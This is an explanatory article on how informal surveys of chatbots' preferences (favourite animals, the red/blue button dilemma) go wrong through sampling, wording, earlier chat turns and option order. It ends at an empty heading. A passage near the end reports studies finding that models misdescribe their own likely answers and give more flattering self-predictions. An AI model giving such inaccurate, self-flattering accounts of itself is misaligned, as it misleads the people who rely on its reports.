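# Asking chatbots for their favourites: how informal preference surveys go wrong

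## What these surveys are and how one is run

An informal preference survey asks several AI chatbots a preference question, meaning one with no correct answer, and counts the answers. The question might be about a favourite animal, a presidential candidate or the best programming language. The person running the survey usually presents the count as a finding about what AI likes or would do. The survey is informal because that person decides how to phrase the question, which models to ask and how to count the answers, and no standard requires them to publish any of these decisions.

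Many of these surveys start as fun. *AI loves octopuses*, a forum post about chatbots' favourite animals, came from two friends' search for silly ways to evaluate AI models. Others are asides in longer pieces. Near the end of *Which button would you press* (Pirate Wires, 2026), an article about a viral dilemma, Evan Milenko reports his "very unscientific test" of four chatbots. Some people run these surveys to look for bias. In *Show HN*, the Hacker News forum thread that introduced a polling site called the AI Roundtable, users shared polls on whether the models would vote for Kamala Harris or Elon Musk, and on which AI company has the higher ethical standards.

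The AI Roundtable lets anyone run such a survey for free. It belongs to Opper, a company that sells access to several hundred AI models through one interface. In *About the AI Roundtable*, Felix Wunderlich traces the site to a riddle that went around in February 2026: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? People pasted the riddle into chatbots and shared screenshots of the answers, which were mostly wrong and varied from person to person. Wunderlich and his colleague José Sabater put the riddle to 53 models ten times each, and to 10,000 people for comparison. They then built a site where others could do something similar with their own questions.

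The asker types a question, picks the models, and chooses a yes/no format, a custom list of options or an open answer. Opper's *AI Roundtable* allows up to 50 models in a Poll and six in a Debate. In a Poll, each model answers once without seeing the other answers. In a Debate, models that disagree in the first round read one another's votes and reasons and may switch sides, so the final votes are not independent. In both formats, another model then writes a summary.

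By 19 November 2026, the site had 32,219 public sessions with 365,103 model responses, or about eleven per session across Polls and Debates, according to Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* (2026). Users wrote 15,935 of the questions in English and 13,824 in Japanese, and the most common subject was AI itself. Some sessions contain riddles or factual questions instead of preference questions.

### The red and blue buttons

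In 2026, people ran polls of both humans and AIs on one preference question. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, posted the question on X on 24 April. His text opens with "Everyone in the world has to take a private vote". Each voter chooses between a red button and a blue one. If blue gets more than half of the votes, nobody dies. If it gets less than half, those who chose blue die and those who chose red live. The rules don't cover an exact half. Urban then asks, "Which button would you press?"

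The YouTuber MrBeast put the dilemma to his followers a few days later, as the journalist Robby Soave (2026) reported. His version is the same except that it opens with "Everyone on earth takes a private vote". Both versions appear in polls of AI models.

The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, explains why people disagree. Anyone who presses red survives, while those who press blue survive only if blue gets a majority. Self-interest therefore favours red, and if everybody pressed red, nobody would die. But some people are certain to press blue, and a red majority would kill them. The vote may then decide whether billions of people live, so even a minute chance of changing the result could justify the risk of pressing blue. A defender of red can reply that morality seldom requires anyone to risk their life for so small a chance of helping. Kreuder doesn't say which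 button is right. The question counts as a preference question because two careful people can accept every fact in it and still press different buttons.

Humans lean towards blue, though how far depends on the poll. Urban's poll, open to anyone on X, drew more than 95,500 votes, 57.9% for blue and 42.1% for red, according to Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question*. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) put almost the same text to 562 American adults, selected to resemble the adult citizen population, and got 64% for blue, 19% for red and 17% not sure. Among those who picked a button, 77% chose blue, 19 points more than on X. A comparison between chatbots and humans on this question can therefore come out quite differently depending on which poll is used.

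YouGov also gave another 550 people the same dilemma with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. Overall, 62% chose yellow, nearly the same share as had chosen blue. But 63% of Republicans chose yellow, compared with 49% for blue, while among independents the share fell from 66% for blue to 52% for yellow. These subgroups have only 150 to 210 people each, so some of the difference may be noise. However, red and blue are party colours in the United States, so labels that ought to be irrelevant may have shifted answers in opposite directions in the two groups, with little effect on the total.

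### From question to claim

Someone gave Urban's text to four models on the Roundtable, in Opper's session *Everyone in the world has to take a private vote*. Red won three to one. The poll was small but included every step of a larger survey.

The survey began with the wording of its question. The asker copied Urban's, but could have asked which button is the right one to press, or which one the model would recommend, and each of those is a different question.

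The wording then became part of a prompt, which is everything the model receives. On the Roundtable, the prompt includes more than the question. In Opper's *How does this work*, a user asked four models only those four words. The replies described a required data format with named fields, including one for crediting another model's argument, and three of the four mentioned the AI Roundtable by name. In this open-answer poll, at least, the models evidently learned from the surrounding text that they were part of a roundtable, although Wunderlich writes that models in a Poll do not know this.

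The surveyor next chooses a panel of models. A panel of four can consist of unrelated models or of models from the same model family, meaning they come from one developer and share training data, methods or an ancestor. The surveyor then gives each model a run, which is a fresh conversation where the model receives the prompt once. A Roundtable Poll gives each model a single run.

Each run produces a reply, which a parser turns into a recorded answer. The parser may be a rule, a program or a person reading the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in this session to vote blue. It compared the dilemma to a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory of a group that does best if everyone cooperates, and the parser recorded its answer as "Blue". Parsing is easy on the Roundtable because the required format has a separate field for the vote. A blogger who lets the models write freely has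 to decide what to record when a model praises blue for most of its reply but settles on red at the end.

Scoring assigns each recorded answer a value. An answer of "red" counts as one vote for red, but the survey also needs a rule for refusals, which are replies that decline to choose, for example by saying that the model has no preferences. Refusals can be common, and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly refused to name a favourite animal in the octopus survey. A survey can drop refusals, count them as a separate answer or ask again until the model names a favourite, and each rule can produce a different result from the same initial replies.

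The tally adds up the scores, here three to one, which Opper labels a supermajority because it exceeds two-thirds. The last step is the claim, where most of the exaggeration happens. In this session, three of four chosen models each picked red once, which is a much narrower finding than the natural headline, "AI would press red". With MrBeast's opening, blue got 8 votes in another Roundtable poll of 15 models and 25 of 49 votes in one of 50 models. The three polls used different sets of models, and each model answered only once per poll, so the totals alone cannot separate the effect of the line-up from chance.

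### Where a reply comes from

A language model's answer depends partly on chance. The model builds a reply out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Temperature and sampling*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a model completing a line of code that begins with "calculate". The token "total" might have a probability of 18%, "sum" 12% and "area" 9%, with thousands of other tokens sharing most of the rest. A model that gives blue a 60% probability and red 40% will answer red in about two runs out of five. If a survey runs that model only once and gets red, the result looks the same as one from a model that always answers red.

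A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T. If the model with 60% on blue answers in a single token, the share of blue rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, at temperature 0.5, and approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. So a low temperature can turn a mild preference into a unanimous result, and a hundred runs at temperature 0 may show little more than one run would.

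Surveyors cannot always set the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that any value a user sends will have no effect. A survey of several developers' models may therefore compare them at different temperatures even if the surveyor requested the same one for each.

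How the question reaches the model also matters. Most people use a chat app, while programmers use an API, an interface through which their own software sends text to the model and receives the reply. An app usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps begin every conversation with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. It adds that the periodic updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. An app may also give the model what it remembers about the user. Wunderlich gives this as one reason for distrusting the car-wash screenshots, which he calls "potentially polluted with user memories and settings".

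The Roundtable queries models through an API, which keeps out user memories, and its Polls use no system prompt. This makes conditions more even across models, but few members of the public use models this way. According to Opper's documentation, people who call the Roundtable from their own code can add a shared system prompt and set a separate temperature for each model, so even results from the same service should be reported with their settings.

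Discrepancies between surveys are hard to explain afterwards. GPT-5.5 chose blue in Milenko's test but red in the 50-model poll, Opper's *Everyone on earth takes a private vote*. The cause could be ordinary variation between runs, an app's system prompt, the Roundtable's required format or MrBeast's slightly different opening. A reader cannot narrow it down because Milenko doesn't say how many runs he did or how he accessed the model.

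### The missing answer key

The right answer to the car-wash riddle is to drive, because the car has to be there. An answer key lets a tester grade the models and helps the tester catch mistakes in the test itself. A preference survey has no answer key, so its mistakes are harder to catch.

In *Miko-bench*, Justin Poehnelt asked AI models to guess the breeds in his mixed-breed puppy from photographs and a short description, and scored 65 of them against a DNA report. He first limited each reply to 1,200 tokens. About 20 models that reason at length before answering used all of it on reasoning and returned nothing. Poehnelt noticed the blank replies, raised the limit to 16,000 tokens and ran every model again.

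Blank answers are easy to spot, with or without a DNA report. But suppose his program had filled each blank with the first breed on the list, without warning him. About 20 models would have appeared to make the same guess, almost certainly a wrong one, and the terrible scores of several capable models would have led him to check the raw replies. If he had asked for the models' favourite breed instead, the same fault would have given one breed close to a third of the vote. That result would have looked like a surprising fact about AI, the kind people publish, rather than an error.

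Smaller faults are harder to see. Suppose a parser cannot read one reply in five and records the first of two options whenever it fails. In a test of 100 questions, with the right answer listed first in half of them, a model that knows every answer scores about 90. The tester checks the ten misses, finds the right answer in each reply and fixes the parser. In a preference survey, a model might pick each of two options in exactly half of 100 runs. The parser reads 40 replies for each option and adds the other 20 to the first. The result is 60 to 40, which looks like a moderate preference. An answer key doesn't expose every fault, since some favour the correct option and raise the score, but a fault like this one lowers the score enough for someone to investigate.

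Agreement between models can't replace a known correct answer. Wunderlich considers agreement among five leading models a stronger signal than one model's answer. Anyone can check the agreed answer to the car wash question against the truth, but there is no such check for the buttons, where a fault that affects every run in the same way, such as a leading phrase or a bad parser rule, can itself produce the agreement. The Roundtable publishes a "win rate" for each model, the share of sessions in which its final vote matched the panel's choice, and GPT-5.6 Sol led in November 2026 with 89.4%. Opper states that this measures agreement with the group, not who was right. A model that tends to pick the first option would score very well if most of the panel did the same.

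## Repeating and rewording an open question

An open question has no list of options, so the model can name anything. If people ask several times for a favourite animal, the answers may differ for three reasons. Random sampling of tokens can produce different replies to identical prompts. The wording may vary, with one person asking for the "favourite" animal and another for the "best". The conversations may also contain different earlier questions and replies, which the model receives along with the new question. A surveyor who sends one prompt many times can accurately measure the randomness between runs, but not the effect of wording or earlier turns.

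### How much a run is worth

Suppose a surveyor asks a model its favourite animal once, and it answers "octopus". At one-sided 95% confidence, this only rules out that the model gives this answer less than 5% of the time, so it might still name a different animal in 19 chats out of 20.

Repeating the question ten times helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. If a model answers "octopus" with probability p, it gives that answer ten times in a row with probability p^10. This is about 0.05 when p is 0.74, so a model that answers "octopus" in all ten runs might still give other answers up to about 26% of the time. For n identical answers, the lowest plausible value of p is 0.05^(1/n). It takes 59 identical answers to bring the possible share of other answers below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. This calculation doesn't apply at temperature 0, where the runs are close to copies of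 one another.

The car-wash riddle has a right answer, but it still shows how much a single run can mislead. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the riddle once and then ten more times. Eleven models got it right the first time, but only five of those were right in all ten repeats. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of the ten.

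The overall share of right answers hardly changed, though, from 21% in the single-run test (11 of 53 replies) to 20% in the repeats (106 of 530). Models that happened to answer right in the single run roughly offset those that happened to answer wrong. In the repeats, 38 of the 53 models gave the same answer all ten times. One run per model can therefore be enough to describe the whole panel, but establishing what one named model prefers takes many more.

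### GPT-5.5 and the two buttons

Roundtable users have submitted the same button question several times, which is close to a repeated run. At least six polls used Tim Urban's text word for word. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* of four models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 pressed blue, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 pressed red. The same four models split three to one for red in another Opper poll and in the Opper session described in the previous section. Only GPT-5.5's answer differed in those two, and its vote for red made the result a "supermajority" instead of a draw.

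GPT-5.5 also pressed blue in an Opper poll of nine models and red in two other Opper polls, of five and six models. That makes two blues and four reds. An exact 95% interval for its rate of pressing blue runs from about 4% to 78%, so six polls are too few to show which button it usually presses. Claude pressed blue all six times and Gemini pressed red all six times. This is much better evidence of a steady answer, although six out of six is still consistent with pressing the other button up to 39% of the time.

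These polls repeat the question word for word, but not always the option labels. One asker used "red button" and "blue button", and another used "Blue" and "Red". In the three polls where the order of the options was recorded, GPT-5.5 picked whichever button came second, so the order may explain its switches just as well as chance does.

GPT-5.5 again gave both answers when the question began with MrBeast's opening, "Everyone on earth". It pressed blue in one Opper poll and red in another with the identical question, though here too the labels differed, if only by a capital letter. It also pressed red in two other Opper polls. In one, which ran each model once, the asker added "BE HONEST" at the end. The other used "Which button do you press?" instead of "would you press".

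GPT-5.5 had already pressed red in most polls without the appeal to honesty, so one more red vote is no evidence that the appeal had any effect, let alone that it made the model more selfish. To find out, someone would have to send both versions of the question dozens of times, with the same labels in the same order.

### Changing the words

For *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington asked 22 models for their favourite animal 113 times each and got 2,486 replies. With that many replies, random variation between runs should change the octopus's share by no more than about two percentage points either way, for that particular mix of models. He then reworded the question by changing the adjective "favourite".

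| Animal asked for | Replies | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 2,486 | Octopus 37%, dolphin 24%, dog 12% |
| Best | 1,701 | Dog 78% |
| Most likeable | 1,323 | Dog 94% |
| Greatest | 1,008 | Whale or blue whale over 40%; human 16% |
| Most wonderful | 3,402 | Dog, dolphin and octopus in the top three |

The reply counts for the four new versions are all multiples of 21, so one of the 22 models may be missing. A single model can shift a pooled percentage by at most about five points, which is far too little to explain these changes.

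Harrington concludes that the models' animal preferences are "largely consistent between prompts". Dog reached the top three under all five versions of the question, cat never got above 3%, and Grok 3 kept naming the tiger in every version except "most likeable". But the winner changed with the wording. Dog's share ranged from 12% to 94%, and octopus fell from 37% to zero for "most likeable". Dogs led cats throughout, but the ratio was about four to one for "favourite", against a median of 40 to one across all his questions. The figures support the claim that a few animals keep coming back, but not that octopus wins under every wording.

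In Harrington's defence, these are different questions. A person can love octopuses best and still call dogs the most likeable animal, so a model that does the same isn't being inconsistent. But this also removes the evidence for his conclusion, because showing consistency between prompts requires prompts that ask the same thing.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats two prompts as versions of one question only if they measure the same thing and keep the task, the answer format and the level of reasoning constant. In an Opper poll that swapped the colours, so that red became the risky button, Claude pressed red and the other three models pressed blue. They followed the payoffs and ignored the colours. Another Opper poll used nearly the same text but had "blue" in one place where "red" belonged. That one word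 broke the condition by making blue both the safe button and the one that could save everybody, and all four models pressed it. The 4–0 result shouldn't be averaged with the others because it came from a different dilemma.

Harrington also tried a change much closer to a paraphrase. Instead of "What is the best animal?" he asked "What animal do you think is the best?", and did the same for the other three adjectives. Dog fell by 14 percentage points on average and dolphin rose by 8. Octopus rose by an average of 19 points on three of the four questions, and stayed at zero for "most likeable". Whales dropped almost to zero for "greatest". Harrington made the change because he thought "greatest" sounded like a request for a fact, and the added words do seem to have turned it into a request for an opinion. Few readers of a headline about AI's top animal would think to check for this difference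 in wording.

A commenter under the post shifted the answers even more by changing a name. The commenter wrote the question as a short script in which Adele asks it and "Kimi" replies, and the model Kimi K2 chose cats in 17 of 20 runs. When "Brad" replaced "Kimi", it chose dogs in 18 of 20. The commenter had varied the earlier prompts slightly, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to be chance variation between runs.

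Surveyors can also overlook the effect of wording in their own results. In May 2026, a forum user asked seven models, in ten set-ups, two questions to see how closely their answers matched effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One prompt asked where the model would donate money. The other asked which jobs are morally best and told the model to pick an answer even though people disagree. Without that instruction, the models mostly hedged.

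The user scored each reply from 0 (no trace of the movement's thinking) to 3 (endorsing the movement by name). The average was 1.4 for the money question and 1.9 for the jobs question, and eight of the ten set-ups got different scores on the two. Gemini 3 scored 0 on money and 3 on jobs in two of its three modes.

The user first wrote that these tendencies seemed robust to slight variations, but later added that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than first thought. One reason was that the user's mother had typed the money question in her own words into the free versions of three chatbots, and the replies contained clearly less of the movement's thinking. A commenter described to Gemini a parent who was shaken by a child's hospital visit and wanted to do more to help, and the replies contained nothing like the movement's thinking. Other rewordings made less difference. Questions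 about Jewish and Muslim giving still brought up some of the movement's favourite charities. Someone else sent the original money question through an API and got the same kind of answers. This dealt with the worry that the chat apps had recognised the user, but it didn't test the effect of different wording.

A formula in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) helps to explain why a steady answer under one wording is weak evidence of a model's underlying lean. It gives the probability of an answer as P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where θ can stand for that lean, m is the push from the framing, for or against the answer, and s sets how sharply the choice follows from the two together. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

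With θ = 0.5, m = 1 and s = 1, the model gives the answer 82% of the time under the favourable framing and 38% under the unfavourable one. If s is 0.25 instead, it does so 99.8% and 12% of the time. Ten runs under either framing would then usually be unanimous or nearly so, but the two framings would give opposite results. The paper recommends asking under each framing rather than only once.

### What came earlier in the chat

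A model's own earlier answers can change the result as much as the wording does. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, in ten new chats each. The answer was octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, and Gemini answered dolphin in the other three.

He then opened three new chats with each model and began by asking for its second-favourite animal. Octopus was again the most common answer, in 11 of 12 chats. When he next asked for the favourite, the models chose crows, ravens or the corvid family in 8 of 12 and octopus in 2.

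Part of this is ordinary consistency, since a model that has already ranked octopus second would contradict itself by putting it first. But if the model had a fixed ranking with octopus at the top, it should have answered the opening question about second place with the next animal down. Octopus seems instead to be the answer these models give when a chat opens with a question about favourites, whichever rank the question mentions. ChatGPT and Grok tended to do the same with ice cream, answering mint chocolate chip whether the question was about their favourite or their second favourite.

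Schwitzgebel's rate was 93% (37 of 40 chats), far above the 37% in *AI loves octopuses*. He suspected that the gap came from the different range of models, the exact prompt, model updates, or something the chatbots had picked up about him. Harrington agreed about the range of models, and added that chat apps have system prompts while his own API calls presumably had none. Nobody has established which of these factors explain the gap.

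Asking a model what it would have said may not be a reliable substitute for repeating the question. In ten chats where octopus had come second and something else first, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen octopus if he had started by asking for its favourite. Every reply was no or probably not. He also asked how often the model would name octopus as its favourite. ChatGPT and Grok put it at or near 0%, though each had named it in ten chats out of ten. Claude, which had also named it every time, gave figures between 2% and 25%.

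David Chalmers has suggested that the "you" in such a chat may be the conversation itself, in which case this particular "you" might really like crows best. Schwitzgebel answers that an accurate reply would then have been that a different respondent, who preferred octopuses, would have existed, but none of the models said this.

Larger experiments support this. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The predictions were no better when the question was about the model itself than when it was about capable AI agents in general, and asking in the first person mainly made the answers more flattering. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances.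 Its remedy is to let the model send the alternative prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. A surveyor can do the same manually by opening a new chat and asking the other question.

Using a new chat for each preference question also keeps one question from affecting the next. This can still happen in a battery (several questions in one prompt), because each answer becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one.

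### Dividing a budget between wordings and runs

If every run starts in a new conversation, earlier turns drop out, and the surveyor has to decide how many wordings to use and how many runs to give each. For W wordings with R runs each, the error follows this formula:

variance of the estimate = (variance between wordings) / W + (variance between runs) / (W × R)

This formula is a shorter version of one that Messing uses for AI evaluations, which also has terms for things like the test questions and the models that grade the replies. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and it is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average over all suitable wordings. Adding wordings shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second.

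Suppose a model answers "octopus" half the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. The variance between wordings is then 0.2² = 0.04. If the surveyor records octopus as 1 and anything else as 0, a single reply has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which the remaining 0.21 is variation between runs.

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total replies | Wording term | Run term | Standard error |
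|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.021 | 25 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.0021 | 21 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.00021 | 20 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.0021 | 8 points |

One reply to each of ten wordings gives a more reliable estimate than a thousand replies to a single wording. Even seven wordings would be enough, since the variance would be 0.25 / 7, or about 0.036, while the variance with a single wording can't fall below 0.04 however many times you run it.

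The estimate from the thousand replies would also look far more precise than it is. The usual margin of error counts only variation between runs, so it would be about three points either way, even though the standard error from the choice of wording alone is 20 points. Messing found in simulations that such margins miss the true value more often as the data grow, because they narrow around an estimate that is off for a reason they don't count.

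Models can be very consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority, ten times at each of two temperatures. Two Qwen3 models produced identical rankings every time, so nine of the ten runs added nothing. GPT-5.1 was much less consistent, with an average correlation of 0.48 between its rankings at temperature 0.

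When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average rankings fell to 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. Each average covered only three runs, so some of the disagreement is chance. But by a standard formula for the reliability of averages, chance alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.74, so the paraphrase must account for most of the drop. They conclude that repeating the prompt and controlling it serve different purposes.

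Wording doesn't always matter this much. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, and in a set of safety ratings the wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. Those tasks have an answer key or a written standard that keeps the replies consistent. A question about favourite animals has neither. Harrington's 14-point shift from "do you think" suggests a standard deviation of about ten points between two close wordings, compared with roughly one point of noise from his runs.

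A small pilot can show which case applies. Before seeing any answers, the surveyor writes perhaps five versions that a reader would accept as the same question, then runs each one ten times. If the results differ by no more than chance would explain, it is sensible to use the remaining budget for more runs. If they differ by more than that, the budget should go to more wordings, and the published result should list the answers for each one, since an average of 50% octopus could come from one version at 90% and another at 10%. The formula also assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ways people might ask. Ten paraphrases that all begin "As an intelligent being, what is your favourite animal?" would share the same bias, and averaging them would not remove it.

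## Listed options, their order and the text around them

Many surveys give the model a list to choose from, as the button polls do. A list makes the replies easy to count, but the surveyor has to choose the options and their order. The model may have a position bias, which is a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, such as first, middle or last. If the surveyor always uses the same order, the result combines this bias with any preference the model has.

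### When order decides the answer

Position bias matters most when the model has little other basis for choosing. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, had five models choose between two answers, once in each order. When the prompt included a passage containing the right answer, order hardly affected most of the models. Gemma 3 12B, for example, was right 91.8% of the time when the right answer came first and 90.7% when it came second.

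The models also compared pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Only one reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind, and the models had to identify it without seeing the original post. Gemma picked the successful reply 30.2% of the time when it came first and 82.3% when it came second. The gap between the two positions, previously one point, was now 52 points. All five models tended to pick the second reply.

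Questions of taste usually resemble the forum task more than the passage task. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives a numerical example of how order can decide the result. Suppose a model scores option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. A wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it is listed first, even though the model slightly prefers B, and B wins by 5.3 to 5 when the order is reversed. If B scored 6, it would win in either order.

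The order of the options has little effect on newer models when a question has a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer through all four positions in the MMLU exam. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 3.6 points between its best and worst positions, and models that reason at length before answering were nearly unaffected. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap was 3.4 points in English but 12.4 in Japanese, the language of more than two-fifths of the questions on the AI Roundtable. Order may still sway a model that does well on this test when it is asked to choose between two animals, because there is no right answer for it to find by reasoning.

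### Thirty pairs of ordinary words

In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (May 2026), Daniel Alonso measured position bias in choices with nothing at stake. He gave 42 models 30 pairs of ordinary words, such as sweet/bitter and river/forest, and told them to choose one and reply with exactly that word. He presented each pair in both orders, with and without a sentence in front, and ran each of these four versions ten times per model at temperature 0.7. Of the 50,400 planned runs, 48,316 produced usable replies.

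Across all four versions combined, the models chose the first option in 60.4% of these replies. Without the extra sentence, they chose it 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% after Alonso swapped the words. Both the position and the words had an effect, because these two figures would be equal if only position mattered and would add up to 100% if only the words mattered.

Tracking the originally first word through both orders separates the two effects. That word won 75.8% of the time when it came first and 40.7% (100 − 59.3) when it came second.

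- Preference for the word: (75.8 + 40.7) / 2 = 58.3%
- Effect of position: (75.8 − 40.7) / 2 = about 17.5 points either way

A survey that used only the original order would have reported 75.8% instead of 58.3%.

The 58.3% is an average over 30 unrelated pairs, so preferences for the first word in some pairs partly cancel out preferences for the second word in others. Individual pairs were often much more lopsided. With both orders combined, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time, "smooth" over "rough" 88.3%, "quiet" over "loud" 87.1% and "fast" over "slow" 86.5%. They chose "triangle" and "oval" equally often.

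They also chose "blue" over "red" 74.4% of the time when the question didn't mention buttons or deaths. Yet red won three to one in the first button poll described above, and when one asker swapped the colours, the models' choices followed the payoffs. A preference for a word can evidently decide a choice when nothing is at stake but be outweighed when the options have different consequences.

Alonso checked whether the models were picking the more common word. It won in only 19 of the 30 pairs, and the gap in frequency explained about 5.5% of the variation between pairs. "Mellow" beat "sharp" with 70% of the replies, although "sharp" is roughly 14 times as common in English. This rules out the simplest explanation based on frequency, but not subtler ones, such as how often each word appears as a one-word answer.

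The article version of *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* reports wide differences between models. Liquid AI's small model LFM2-24B-A2B chose the first word 82.4% of the time and had almost no preference between the words themselves. Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose the first word 47.8% of the time, which is close to even, but its word preferences were equivalent to an average split of 90 to 10. GPT-5.4 chose the second word 65.2% of the time.

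GPT-5.5 pressed whichever button came second in all three polls where the order was recorded. If each button were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in eight, so those polls alone are weak evidence that order mattered. A similar lean in the model's predecessor makes order a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.5's switches.

Opposite leanings can also partly cancel out when models' answers are combined. Together, LFM2 and GPT-5.4 would choose the first word about 59% of the time, which makes order look less important than it is for either model. The surveyor therefore has to check each model separately.

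### One sentence before the question

In half of his runs, Alonso put a single sentence before the choice. These sentences gave no instructions and didn't mention the options, but he expected most of them to suggest one of the two words.

| Sentence before the choice | Word it should favour | Share without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee was served without milk while the meeting started. | Bitter | 10.1% | 99.8% |
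| A turtle crossed the garden path while nobody interrupted it. | Slow | 13.6% | 99.4% |
| The stairwell light flickered near the door to the basement. | Down | 17.6% | 95.5% |
| The bakery case was almost empty by the time the queue moved. | Sweet | 90.3% | 38.3% |
| The alarm was set before the bag was packed. | Morning | 73.7% | 48.3% |
| The runners waited for the signal at the start line. | Fast | 86.5% | 70.4% |

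The first three sentences worked as intended and nearly reversed the result. The other three had the opposite effect, as did another sentence about light coming through a window, which lowered "yellow" from 54.3% to 45.7%. Alonso suggests that "almost empty" made the bakery sentence bring to mind absence rather than cake. The alarm sentence arguably describes the night before.

Alonso's results suggest another possible explanation, that any sentence placed before the choice weakens the model's default answer. He used two sentences for most pairs. The coffee and bakery sentences both raised "bitter", and the turtle and runner sentences both raised "slow". All four sentences that backfired were meant to favour a word that was already ahead. Testing this explanation would require deliberately neutral sentences, which the study did not include.

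A model may also take the choice to be about the preceding text. After a remark about coffee without milk, it could reasonably read "sweet or bitter" as a question about the coffee and answer "bitter", even if it still prefers "sweet". An anecdote or a friendly introduction can therefore change what the survey measures by changing what the question means.

Position mattered much less with a sentence in front. The first-listed word's share, averaged over both orders, fell from 67.5% to 53.3%. This fits what Labruna and colleagues found, since the sentence gave the models something other than order to base their choice on.

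### From word pairs to opinion surveys

Choosing between "cup" and "plate" is very different from expressing a value, so order may not matter in the same way in opinion surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale such as "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers reversed the scale and, separately, changed whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of its answer.

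These changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on the four-point scale, but it equals the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. Reversing a list could therefore matter as much as a typical difference between countries. If a survey finds that a model's answers are closer to one country's than another's, the layout could be the reason.

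The surrounding text mattered too. When the models compared job application letters written to express different cultural values, the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues expected the role to make no difference, but it significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine mostly small models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. Each model answered the original and 11 altered versions of every question 25 times, giving 167,400 replies in all. All nine models favoured the last option. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last instead of first.

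*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found that reversing the options left the distribution of answers completely unchanged for 69% of the questions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% with Llama 3.3 70B and 8% with Llama 3.1 8B. The test is strict, because a model that varies between runs can fail it by chance. Even so, for all nine models, reversing the options changed the distribution on more questions than removing "don't know" did.

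These results support Alonso's finding that order matters, but his models mostly favoured the first option and Rupprecht's the last. Columbia Business School describes a study in which ChatGPT overwhelmingly favoured the first, no matter how the researchers wrote the prompt. The direction can also change within one model. When Yin and colleagues asked three older models which of two colours was best for a child's room, the models tended to pick the first when both colours were suitable and the second when both were poor. A surveyor therefore can't apply a standard correction for position and has to measure the bias for each question.

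Questions without a right answer don't always produce a large position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about cultural values, each with ten options, and found that position had a negligible effect on the choices. However, the study pooled the models, so opposite biases could have cancelled out.

### What asking in both orders repairs

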